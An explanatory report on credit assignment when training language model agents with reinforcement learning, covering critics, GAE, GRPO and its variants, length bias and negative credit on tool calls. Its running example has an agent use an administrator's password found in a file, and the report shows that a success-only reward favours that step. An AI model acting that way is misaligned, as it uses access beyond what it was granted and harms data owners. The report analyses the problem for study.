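# Credit assignment to individual steps in reinforcement learning of language model agents

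## What is credit assignment, and what does a learned critic add?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of an agent's actions caused a later reward. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trace the term to Minsky's 1961 work and note that behavioural researchers in the 1940s called the same difficulty the "distal reward problem".

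The problem is acute for language model agents, which work on a task through repeated actions, such as searching, clicking or running code, and read the result of each before choosing the next. Training often gives the agent only one number for the whole attempt, at the end, to mark success or failure. Zhang (2026), in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic*, estimates that a typical attempt takes 10 to more than 100 rounds of action and reply. In one set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, agents averaged about 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

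### How an agent learns from a reward

At each point in a task, the model reads a context containing the instruction, the earlier history and the latest observation, then writes a response that contains an action. The environment (a website, a file system, a simulator) carries out the action and returns a new observation. One response and the environment's reply make up a *step*, which many papers call a "turn". The *state* is the situation in which the agent acts. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines it for language model agents as the full interaction history plus the newest input. The *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in each state. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is the full sequence of steps in one attempt, and an *outcome reward* is given once, for the result of the whole trajectory.

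Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle. The current policy attempts a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores the trajectories, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then produces new trajectories. The model learns about any single step, such as step 12, only from the final score, because nobody shows it the right action for that step. A rule determines how much of the score each step receives.

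Much of the evidence on such rules comes from two simulated environments. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) sets household tasks in text, such as heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table, with a limit of 50 steps. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulates a shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent searches and clicks to match a written request. The agent receives a single reward between 0 and 1 when it buys, and a reward of 1 counts as success.

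### Return, value and advantage in a small example

A three-step task is enough to define the remaining terms. An agent must write a report on restricted data. In step 1, it lists the available sources, in the same way in every rollout. In step 2, it either requests access, which is safe, or uses an administrator's password that it found in a file, which is unsafe. In step 3, it writes a database query, which earns an outcome reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The policy chooses each option in step 2 half the time. Its query is correct in 50% of cases after it requests access and in 90% after it uses the password, because the administrator's account shows more of the database.

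The *return* from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Many methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The example uses γ = 1, so the return from every step equals the outcome reward.

The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from following the current policy from that state. At the start it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7, and listing the sources doesn't change it. A request for access lowers it to 0.5, and the password raises it to 0.9. After the query it is 1 or 0, because the outcome is known.

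The *advantage* of an action measures how much better it is than the policy's average action in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. For the password, Q is 0.9 and V is 0.7, so the advantage is 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2. For the request, Q is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2.

Suppose there are four rollouts. In A and B, the agent uses the password and succeeds. In C and D, it requests access, and it succeeds only in C.

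| Rollout | Step 2 | Step 3 | Outcome reward | Advantage, step 1 | Advantage, step 2 | Advantage, step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | password | right query | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| B | password | right query | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| C | request | right query | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| D | request | wrong query | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |

The right query gets +0.5 in C but only +0.1 in A and B, where success was already likely before the agent wrote it. Each row adds up to the outcome reward minus the starting value of 0.7, because each advantage here is the change in value across one step (plus any reward on the way), and the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, prove this identity for any trajectory in a deterministic environment.

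When the environment is itself random, the sum needs another term. Pan and Schölkopf call the advantages "skill" and the extra term "luck", which is the part of the return that came from how the environment happened to respond. Suppose a reviewer grants each access request with probability 0.5, and the agent succeeds only if its request is granted, in which case it always does. The request is still worth 0.5. After a refusal, the value falls from 0.7 to 0, but only −0.2 of that change comes from the agent's decision to ask. The other −0.5 is luck, because it comes from the reviewer's random refusal. WebShop doesn't need the luck term because its pages and search engine are deterministic, but tasks with live websites or human users do.

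In the table, the unsafe step has an exact advantage of +0.2 and the safe step has exactly −0.2. The reward measures task success, and using the password makes success more likely, so correct credit assignment favours using it even though it is unsafe. A better credit assignment method, applied to this reward, would teach the agent to use the password more efficiently.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

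Most methods for training these agents are policy gradient methods: they estimate in which direction to move the model's parameters θ so that the expected return rises. In its common form the estimate is

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Gₜ − b(sₜ)) ]

J is the expected return, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took at step t, and Gₜ is the return from that step. The factor ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes this action more probable. The bracket after it sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it, and credit assignment is the choice of what to put in the bracket.

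The term b(sₜ) is the *baseline*, an amount subtracted from the return. It may depend on the state but not on the action taken there. Subtracting such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions in a state sum to 1 and the baseline's contribution therefore averages to zero. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues showed in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* that adding any function of the state doesn't affect their theorems, but the choice of function can substantially change the variance of the estimate. They recommended using the best available approximation of the value. With V(s) as the baseline, the bracket becomes a noisy estimate of the advantage.

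In the example, step 2's update to the odds of using the password is much noisier with some credit signals than with others. The two choices are equally likely, so their gradient factors have the same size and opposite signs, taken here as +1 for the password and −1 for the request. With the raw return in the bracket, the average update is 0.2 and its variance is 0.66. Subtracting the value of 0.7 keeps the average at 0.2 and cuts the variance to 0.17. The remaining variance comes entirely from step 3, whose success or failure affects the credit given to step 2. With the true advantage in the bracket, the variance is zero because every rollout gives the same update, whether it is +1 × 0.2 or −1 × −0.2.

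In all these cases the average update moves the policy towards the password. Noise makes that movement slower and more erratic but does not prevent it.

### What the critic adds

The true values are unknown in a real task, so a learned model called a *critic* predicts them. Li and colleagues, for instance, start the critic from a pretrained language model and add an output that gives a single number for a state. They train it to reduce the squared difference between that number and the discounted return that followed.

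With a critic one can judge a step before the task is over. The basic quantity is the temporal-difference residual,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

which is the reward at step t plus the change in predicted value across the step. If the critic is exact, δₜ is on average equal to the advantage. If the critic is wrong, so is δₜ. The alternative is to wait for the actual return and subtract V(sₜ), which is right on average even with a poor critic but picks up the noise of every later step.

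Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed and named, blends the two:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + … = δₜ + γλ Âₜ₊₁

The parameter λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1. At λ = 0, only the step's own residual counts. At λ = 1, the predictions in between cancel, as they did in the table, leaving the discounted return minus V(sₜ).

With an exact critic and λ = 0, the safe choice gets a credit of −0.2 in both rollouts C and D, which is its true advantage. With λ = 1, it gets +0.3 in C and −0.7 in D. The average is still −0.2, but C alone would suggest that the request had helped. Even λ = 0.95, a common setting, gives +0.275 and −0.675. Low λ looks better on every count so far.

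That changes once the critic makes mistakes. Suppose it predicts 0.7 after step 2 whichever choice the agent made, because it has not learned that the password matters. At λ = 0, step 2 now receives zero credit in every rollout, and more rollouts would not help unless the critic improved. At λ = 1, the credit still averages +0.2 for the password and −0.2 for the request. Lowering λ therefore reduces variance but makes the credit depend more on the critic, whose errors introduce bias. Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse because more samples can average out variance, whereas bias can stop an algorithm from converging or lead it to a solution that is not even locally optimal.

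Setting the discount γ below 1 also reduces variance, but it biases the estimate of the undiscounted objective even with a perfect critic, whereas setting λ below 1 introduces bias only where the critic is inaccurate. The bias from γ arises because effects that arrive much later than about 1/(1 − γ) steps count for almost nothing. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.95 for both parameters at the step level, which gives a horizon of about 20 steps. In an environment such as ALFWorld, where the original limit was 50 steps, a decisive action at step 3 of a long task would therefore get less credit than it deserves.

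A critic also requires extra compute. Chen and colleagues found that a critic with as many layers as the policy took up about a quarter of each training step's time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, finds that methods without a critic dominate current practice. These methods typically compare a rollout with the average of other rollouts of the same task. All the advantages of GAE described above also depend on the critic being reasonably accurate, which is an empirical question.

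### Credit per token, per step and per trajectory

The formulas do not define what counts as one action. In the token-level formulation, each token is an action and the state is all the text before it. In the step-level formulation, which *SeeUPO* (2026) calls sequence-level, each whole response is an action. Trajectory-level credit assigns a single number to the entire attempt. When the model answers a question in one response, the step and the trajectory are the same, which is one reason methods from mathematical reasoning do not carry over to agents unchanged.

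Rollout C receives different credit at each level. Trajectory-level credit, with the starting value as the baseline, gives +0.3 to all of it, including the request. Step-level credit gives the three steps 0, −0.2 and +0.5. Token-level credit divides the steps further. If the query's success depended on naming the right table, the +0.5 of step 3 would go to the tokens of the table's name, and the rest of the query would get nothing.

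Popular algorithms differ in how they assign credit to tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic and limits how far each update can move the policy, normally computes a separate advantage for every token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic and assigns one advantage to the whole trajectory, so every token in it shares the same value (*Resolving Action Bottleneck*, 2026). This report calls this *uniform credit*.

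Assigning credit more finely does not always help, because the finer-grained values have to be estimated. Li and colleagues argue that token-level values are hard to learn in agent tasks because the state changes in two different ways. Each token within a response extends the state by one token, while the environment adds a whole block of text between responses. They contend that a critic trained on both kinds of transition drifts towards an averaged prediction. Their method, turn-PPO, predicts one value per step and gives the whole response one advantage.

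The comparison by Chen and colleagues supports them in part. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a reward only at the end, step-level PPO solved 78% of puzzles and token-level PPO solved 35%. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, step-level PPO did better on ALFWorld, but token-level PPO did slightly better on WebShop. Chen and colleagues' own method, VETTA, estimates both step-level and token-level advantages. It sets the average credit for a response to the step's advantage and uses the token-level estimates only to redistribute credit among the response's tokens. On WebShop with the same small model, VETTA reached 72.8% success, compared with 67.4% for token-level credit alone and 59.8% for step-level credit alone. Adding the two advantages together reached only 55.0%.

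These gaps deserve some caution. The result with step-level credit rose from 59.8% to 68.0% when the critic learned only step values, which is a larger change than the difference between the two levels. Chen and colleagues' error bars for WebShop come from repeatedly sampling the same trained model, so they don't cover variation between training runs. The case for crediting steps separately seems fairly strong on these tasks, but the case for crediting individual tokens is weaker and may depend on the environment.

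## What happens to step-level credit when the critic is replaced by an average over rollouts?

GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward over a handful of rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method for mathematical reasoning, drops the critic because it needs extra memory and computation, and because it is hard to train one that is accurate at every token when usually only the last token receives a reward. According to *G3PO* (2026), many people now see GRPO as PPO's successor and the most widely adopted policy optimization method.

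Without a critic, the algorithm has no estimate of the value of intermediate states. It uses the average over rollouts as a single baseline for the whole task, so every step in a rollout gets the same credit.

### Five baselines without a critic

Suppose N rollouts of one task earn the outcome rewards R₁ to R_N. GRPO gives every token of rollout i the advantage

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

The group mean estimates the value of the starting state, which a critic would otherwise predict. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the rewards of all tasks on a common scale. GRPO also keeps PPO's clipping, averages the loss over the tokens of each response and adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

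REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each rollout only with the others:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (N − 1)

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this older estimator, RLOO, to language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the baseline leaves out the rollout's own reward so that it is independent of the action being evaluated, which keeps the gradient estimate exactly unbiased. Using the group mean instead makes very little practical difference. If bᵢ is the RLOO baseline for rollout i, the N rewards sum to Rᵢ + (N − 1)bᵢ, so Rᵢ − mean(R) equals (N − 1)/N times the RLOO advantage. The learning rate can absorb that constant factor.

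ReMax runs one extra rollout, in which the policy always picks its most probable token, and subtracts that rollout's reward:

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − R(greedy)

The reference rollout needs no training and does not depend on the sampled actions. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists three properties that ReMax relies on: fast simulation, deterministic transitions and trajectory-level rewards. Of these three, an agent on a live website often has only trajectory-level rewards.

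REINFORCE++ takes its statistics from the whole batch, across tasks:

Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(batch)) / std(batch)

A batch contains far more rollouts than a group, so its statistics are more stable. The method also doesn't need several rollouts of each task, but it gives easy and hard tasks the same baseline.

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It keeps only the subtraction,

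Âᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R)

and also drops GRPO's division by the length of each response. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions because neither appears when they derive the policy gradient.

The four rollouts in the data-access example earned rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. For the table, suppose the greedy rollout succeeds and the batch contains one other, harder task with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1.

| Method | Credit for every step of A, B and C | Credit for every step of D |
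|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| GRPO | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| RLOO | +0.33 | −1 |
| ReMax | 0 | −1 |
| REINFORCE++ | +1 | −1 |

The GRPO figures use the standard deviation with N in the denominator. With N − 1 they would be +0.5 and −1.5.

Many of these numbers are poor estimates of the true advantages. In rollout C, the agent requested access and then wrote a correct query. The request lowered the chance of success and has a true advantage of −0.2, but every method gives it positive credit except ReMax, which gives it zero. The query has a true advantage of +0.5 but gets no more credit than the request. In rollout D, the agent began by listing the sources, as in the other rollouts. That step has a true advantage of zero, yet all five methods penalise it as heavily as the wrong query that caused the failure.

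However, the optimizer adds up the contributions of all the rollouts, and the sums are much more accurate. With the undivided credit, listing the sources gets +0.25 three times and −0.75 once, which adds up to zero. The password gets +0.25 on average, and its true advantage is +0.2. The request gets +0.25 in C and −0.75 in D, or −0.25 on average, and its true advantage is −0.2.

### Why uniform credit is right on average

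This agreement is not a coincidence of the example. Take any step t of a rollout with outcome reward R, and a baseline b that does not depend on what the agent does in that rollout. The step contributes

∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (R − b)

to the update. Hold the state and the action fixed, and average over everything that might happen afterwards. The average of R is then Q(sₜ, aₜ), by the definition of Q, so the average contribution is

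∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − b)

Next, we average over the actions that the policy might take in this state. Any amount c that is the same for all of them drops out, as with any baseline, so replacing b with V(sₜ) leaves the average unchanged. The bracket then becomes Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ), the true advantage. A single number per rollout, copied to every step, therefore gives the same expected update as perfect step-level credit.

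The proof needs two conditions. The rollouts must be on-policy, meaning the current policy generated them, and the baseline must not depend on the rollout's own actions. RLOO meets the second condition exactly, and the plain group mean meets it up to a factor of (N − 1)/N in the expected gradient. When both conditions hold, coarse credit adds variance to the gradient estimate but not bias. Many accounts of GRPO omit this and describe uniform credit as wrong.

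The same argument shows why a step's credit can leave out rewards from earlier steps. Suppose the agent had already earned 0.1 for listing the sources before choosing between the password and the request. It keeps the 0.1 whichever it picks, so this amount is another c and contributes nothing on average. Including it would normally just add noise. Liu and colleagues therefore replace the total reward with the return from each step onward. With only an outcome reward, there are no earlier rewards to drop, and the return-based estimate gives uniform credit when every step has the same baseline.

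He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, extend the result to tasks in which each token has a true reward that nobody can observe. If the score for the whole response equals the discounted sum of those hidden rewards, it still yields an unbiased policy gradient. They conclude that GRPO, RLOO and ReMax can all capture token-level information. The theorem doesn't fully support the paper's title, though, because an unbiased estimate may need a very large number of rollouts to become accurate. He and colleagues expect PPO to have an advantage, partly because its baseline is more accurate.

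In the example, the update for step 2 had a variance of 0.17 with the exact value as the baseline. RLOO's baseline is an estimate, which raises the variance to 0.24 with a group of four and to 0.20 with a group of eight. Larger groups reduce the variance further, but they can't remove the 0.17 that comes from step 3.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models can tolerate this noise because a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens. They trained models to satisfy human preferences and varied the λ of generalized advantage estimation. Lowering λ from 1, which relies more on the critic, steadily reduced the reward. Plain REINFORCE, which credits the whole response at once, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. These experiments used single responses with no environment. They accept that trading some bias for less variance is worthwhile in a highly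 random environment, and many agent tasks seem closer to that case.

### The cost over 100 steps

Zhang estimates that with 100 steps and a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is "roughly 100×" worse than for a single response. Zhang's argument is that the variance of the total gradient grows in proportion to the number of steps. This linear growth is a reasonable approximation because each step adds its own random direction, multiplied by the same R − b, and the directions of different steps are uncorrelated.

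A signal-to-noise ratio usually compares the mean with the standard deviation, which grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If one step out of 100 is decisive and the others add only noise, the ratio falls by a factor of about 10.

A calculation based on the size of the signal gives the same factor. In a deterministic environment, the average squared advantages of the steps add up to the variance of the outcome reward. In the example they are 0, 0.04 and 0.17, which sum to 0.21, the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability 0.7. A right-or-wrong reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so if 100 steps matter equally, the typical advantage of each is at most √(0.25/100) = 0.05, compared with 0.5 when a single step decides the outcome.

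The smaller signal and the larger noise could combine to give a factor of 100, but only if every step mattered a little, the noise from all the steps fell on the same parameters, and learning at one step were useless at the others. Zhang's argument covers only the growth in variance, which supports a factor of 10. Noise falls with the square root of the number of rollouts, so making up for a tenfold loss takes 100 times as many. The figure of 100 is therefore a better estimate of the extra data needed than of the loss in signal. The next section covers the empirical question of how much this hurts real agents.

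### Where bias does enter

GRPO training commonly divides by the standard deviation, divides by length, and clips on old data. Each of these breaks the conditions of the proof or changes the objective, and their effects on step-level credit are quite different.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each task counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the N rollouts succeed, the standard deviation is σ = √(k(N − k))/N. GRPO's update for the task is σ times the difference between the average gradient factor of the successful rollouts and that of the failed ones. Without the division, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. In the example, σ is 0.43 and σ² is 0.19.

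GRPO therefore gives more weight than Dr. GRPO to tasks that almost always succeed or almost always fail. With very large groups, it weights a small gain in the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so it maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. Bay and Yearick applied the formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Problems with a rate below 10% or above 90% contributed 13.9% of the total gradient without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. With groups of eight, the share rose less in their simulation, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

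Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO when the easiest tasks seem to dominate the updates. *DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still weights each question by p(1 − p), so a difficulty bias persists. But this factor is part of the gradient of the success rate itself, which changes slowly when a policy nearly always succeeds or fails, so it is a bias only if the average success rate is the wrong objective.

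The extra weight on hard tasks may be useful. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 tasks, each with its own one-parameter policy. On the quarter of tasks that were hardest at the start, the average success rate reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. Since the simulated tasks shared no parameters, the result can't show whether the emphasis on hard tasks would harm performance on other tasks.

The division matters much less for step-level credit than the dispute suggests, because it applies the same factor to every step of every rollout in a group. With right-or-wrong rewards, it changes the size of a task's expected update but not its direction, because for any given k, the successful and failed rollouts are still ordinary samples of successful and failed behaviour.

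Length weighting distorts the credit of individual steps. The original GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. Consider two actions that each lead to success half the time, so neither has an advantage. After the first action, all rollouts are 1,000 tokens long. After the second, successful rollouts are 1,000 tokens long and failed ones are 10,000. With a baseline of 0.5, the first action's credit averages zero. For the second, each success contributes +0.5/1,000 and each failure only −0.5/10,000, so its average credit is positive. Training would make the second action more probable only because its failures are longer.

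Liu and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics questions with both methods. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. They also found the same length weighting in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's theoretical objective does not contain it. The remedy is to divide by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. Agents seem especially exposed to length bias, because a failing agent can keep trying things until it reaches its step limit.

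The remaining source of bias is old data. Like PPO, GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that generated it. With clipping, moving ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε can't increase the objective further. Immediately after sampling, ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. After several updates on the same rollouts, the gradient is biased for two reasons. The ratio corrects for the changed probability of one token, but the states before it and the outcome after it still come from the old policy. Clipping also removes the gradient from only some tokens.

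This matters more when the data are older. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that switching it off did no meaningful harm. *DeepSeekMath* avoided the problem by making one update per batch of rollouts. Training for long agent tasks may have to use older data, because some rollouts take far longer to finish than others.

### Groups with equal rewards

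When all rollouts of a task earn the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is zero in this case, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator. The group then has no effect on the policy, apart from any penalty for moving away from the reference model.

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a fraction pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ of groups of N rollouts will all succeed or all fail, and so provide no gradient. In the example, with p = 0.7 and four rollouts, that is about 25% of groups. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, it is 66% of groups of eight. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 have equal rewards. The tested model had either solved or failed all 64 recorded attempts on 11.2% of the problems, so drawing more samples from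 those records would never produce unequal rewards.

Dr. GRPO and RLOO have the same limitation. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples new ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this method gave the fastest progress on the hardest tasks but required 3.5 times as many samples. ReMax and REINFORCE++ can still produce a gradient because their baselines come from outside the group, but it is still the same for every step.

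Averaging over rollouts can lose the differences between steps that step-level credit is meant to capture. Suppose all four rollouts of the data-access task succeed, two with the password and two with a request. The group average gives every step zero credit. An exact critic would still give the password +0.2 and the request −0.2, because the two choices lead to different chances of success.

When the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, minor parts of the reward also have more influence on the advantages. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem for rewards that combine correctness with a bonus for, say, brevity. If all responses are correct, the bonus alone determines the advantages, so a correct response can get negative credit for being long. If all are wrong, a short wrong response gets positive credit. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. Rewards of 1, 1,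 1 and 0.99 produce the same GRPO advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, which are +0.58 for the first three responses and −1.73 for the last. The same rescaling affects small penalties for unsafe actions, as discussed in a later section.

### Step rewards within GRPO

GRPO can also use rewards for individual steps. *DeepSeekMath* tested a version with process supervision, in which a trained process reward model scores each reasoning step of each answer. The method normalises each score by subtracting the mean of all the scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own reasoning step onward. This excludes scores from earlier steps, in line with the proof above.

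Suppose two answers have two reasoning steps each. The model scores the steps 0.8 and 0.6 in the first answer, and 0.8 and 0.2 in the second. Normalised across all four steps, the scores become +0.82 and 0 in the first answer, and +0.82 and −1.63 in the second. A step's credit is the sum of its own normalised score and those of the steps after it, so the first step gets +0.82 in the first answer but −0.82 in the second, where the next step scored badly. Credit now varies within a rollout, but each step's credit still includes the noise from all later steps.

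A less obvious problem arises when answers differ in their number of reasoning steps. The method subtracts the mean once for every remaining score, so the total subtracted depends on how many more steps the model writes, which makes it an invalid baseline. If every remaining score is one standard deviation above the mean, three of them give a credit of +3 and five give +5. The model can therefore increase its credit by adding steps that score well, whether or not they help to solve the problem. When scores are below average, it increases its credit by stopping early. *DeepSeekMath* nevertheless reports better results with process supervision than with outcome supervision for a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks.

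Sullivan and Koller (2025) argue in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that ordinary GRPO already contains step rewards. When several rollouts begin with identical text, the loss is the same as if each shared stretch had its own reward, equal to the average outcome of the rollouts that share it. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all the tokens in the group.

The data-access example illustrates this if the agent always words the same choice identically. All four rollouts share the listing of sources. Its average outcome of 0.75 equals the group mean, so its credit is zero. A and B share the password, which has an average outcome of 1 and a credit of +0.25. C and D share the request, which has an average outcome of 0.5 and a credit of −0.25. This is the same arithmetic as earlier in this section, before any division by the standard deviation.

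The two losses are identical, so writing one in the form of the other adds no information and removes no noise. The result therefore does not support Sullivan and Koller's suggestion that GRPO may not need to be adapted to step rewards.

Their evidence that shared openings are common is also weaker than it looks, because a group counts if just two of its responses start with the same few words. By that measure, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings in a training run on mathematics questions with groups of six. It is more useful to know that the shared portion grew as the model's accuracy levelled off and its answers became more alike.

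Sullivan and Koller describe what they consider a flaw. In their example, three of six rollouts share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the others receive 0.5 each. The opening's average reward of 0.33 is below the group mean of 0.42, so training makes the opening less probable, even though the best rollout starts with it. Because three rollouts contain the opening, the loss counts this reduction three times. Their modification, λ-GRPO, divides each token's loss by the number of rollouts that share it.

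This is probably not a flaw in credit assignment. An exact critic would also give the opening a negative advantage if the current policy did badly after it. Counting a common opening more often is also correct, because the policy gradient is an average over what the policy does. λ-GRPO therefore introduces a bias towards rare openings. This may help exploration, and the results are fairly encouraging. Its average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was higher than GRPO's in three of four comparisons. The largest gain was from 48.4% to 55.8%, but GRPO's 48.4% was below the untrained model's 51.8%.

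For agents, the implied step rewards are likely to fade quickly. Two responses that click the same button after differently worded reasoning share a prefix only up to the first different token, and after that each rollout has only its own outcome. Comparing actions taken in the same environment state, regardless of the preceding text, requires a different kind of baseline, which a later section describes.

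## When does equal credit for every step harm an agent?

Uniform credit gives the right update on average, so any harm must come from noise, old data or implementation details. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proposes one mechanism, in which the total credit on an agent's tool calls can be negative even when most rollouts succeed.

The main experiment used multi-turn GRPO, which gives every step equal credit, to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code. Validation accuracy rose to 38.95% after 200 updates and then fell to 26.64% after 500, below the 35% of a reference without tools. The model kept calling tools, with at least one call in 68% of rollouts over the first 200 updates and 72% over the next 300, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69% to 48%. The average number of calls rose from 1.1 to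 2.0 in failed rollouts and stayed at about 1.1 in successful ones.

### How credit on tool calls becomes negative

This version of GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation over steps instead of rollouts, so the reward of a five-step rollout counts five times. Suppose that the successful rollouts of a task contain M₊ steps in total and the failed ones M₋. With right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages are

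A₊ = √(M₋/M₊) and A₋ = −√(M₊/M₋)

Let m₊ and m₋ be the average number of tool-call tokens per step in successful and failed rollouts. The credit on all tool-call tokens then sums to

M₊m₊A₊ + M₋m₋A₋ = √(M₊M₋) · (m₊ − m₋)

The square root is positive, so the sum is negative exactly when failed rollouts contain more tool-call tokens per step than successful ones. The success rate affects the size of the sum but not its sign.

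For example, suppose three of four rollouts each take two steps, a 50-token tool call and then a correct answer. The fourth makes three such calls and then answers wrongly. The successes average 25 tool-call tokens per step, and the failure averages 37.5. Normalizing rewards across all ten steps gives each step in a successful rollout an advantage of +0.816 and each step in the failed one −1.225. The three successes together contain 150 tool-call tokens, as does the failure, so the advantages summed over all tool-call tokens come to about −61, even though three of the four rollouts succeeded.

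Every rollout in this environment ends with one step that contains no tool call. If tool calls are equally long, longer rollouts therefore have more tool-call tokens per step, so the condition will usually hold when failures take more steps. In the main experiment, m₊ − m₋ averaged −24 tokens over the first 200 updates and −122 over the next 300. It was also negative on all four mathematics datasets in a further comparison, where training accuracy ranged from 31% to 78%.

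### Length weighting and retries

The condition above assumes a *token-mean* loss, which averages over all generated tokens, so a rollout with twice as many tokens has twice the weight. A *trajectory-mean* loss first averages within each rollout and then across rollouts, which gives them all the same weight. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* computes the tool credit both ways for the same 500 batches:

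| | Negative with token-mean | Positive with token-mean |
|---|---|---|
| Positive with trajectory-mean | 368 | 91 |
| Negative with trajectory-mean | 36 | 5 |

Length weighting turned positive credit negative in 368 of the 500 batches (73.6%), or 80% of the 459 that were positive to begin with. Tool credit was negative in 81% of batches with token-mean weighting, compared with only 8% with trajectory-mean weighting. Length weighting therefore accounts for most of the negative signs in this experiment, so the paper's term for the effect, "amplifier", seems too weak.

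Token-mean weighting still has an advantage, because it avoids the length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO. Switching to trajectory-mean weighting would make the tool credit mostly positive, but it would bring that bias back because it divides by a rollout's length.

Retries after errors also increase the negative credit. If the final answer is wrong, every retry gets negative credit, including one that fixes the error. In evaluation rollouts after 500 updates, the model called a tool again in the next step 89% of the time when its first call failed and 12% of the time when it succeeded. The median length of the text after the first call was 2,048 tokens when the call failed and 107 when it succeeded. For all four models tested on mathematics, retry rates were higher in failed rollouts than in successful ones (61% against 36% for the 3B model).

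### The remedy and its gains

The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), adds three components to multi-turn GRPO:

- *Advantage Projection* works on the tool-call tokens of each task. If their average advantage is negative, it adds the same amount to all of them to bring the average up to zero. In the example above it would add 0.204, giving +1.02 in the successes and −1.02 in the failure.
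- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of rollouts that used a tool with that of rollouts that answered directly. It adds a multiple of the difference to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. The adjustment is smaller when either kind of rollout is rare.
- *Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from successful rollouts and trains the model to reproduce them in their original contexts.

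Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 4.61 points for a 1.5B model (from 28.63% to 33.24%), 3.61 points for a 3B model (from 39.90% to 43.51%), 3.38 points for a 7B model, and 1.56 points for a 1B Llama model. On WebShop, the success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

### Does negative credit suppress tool use?

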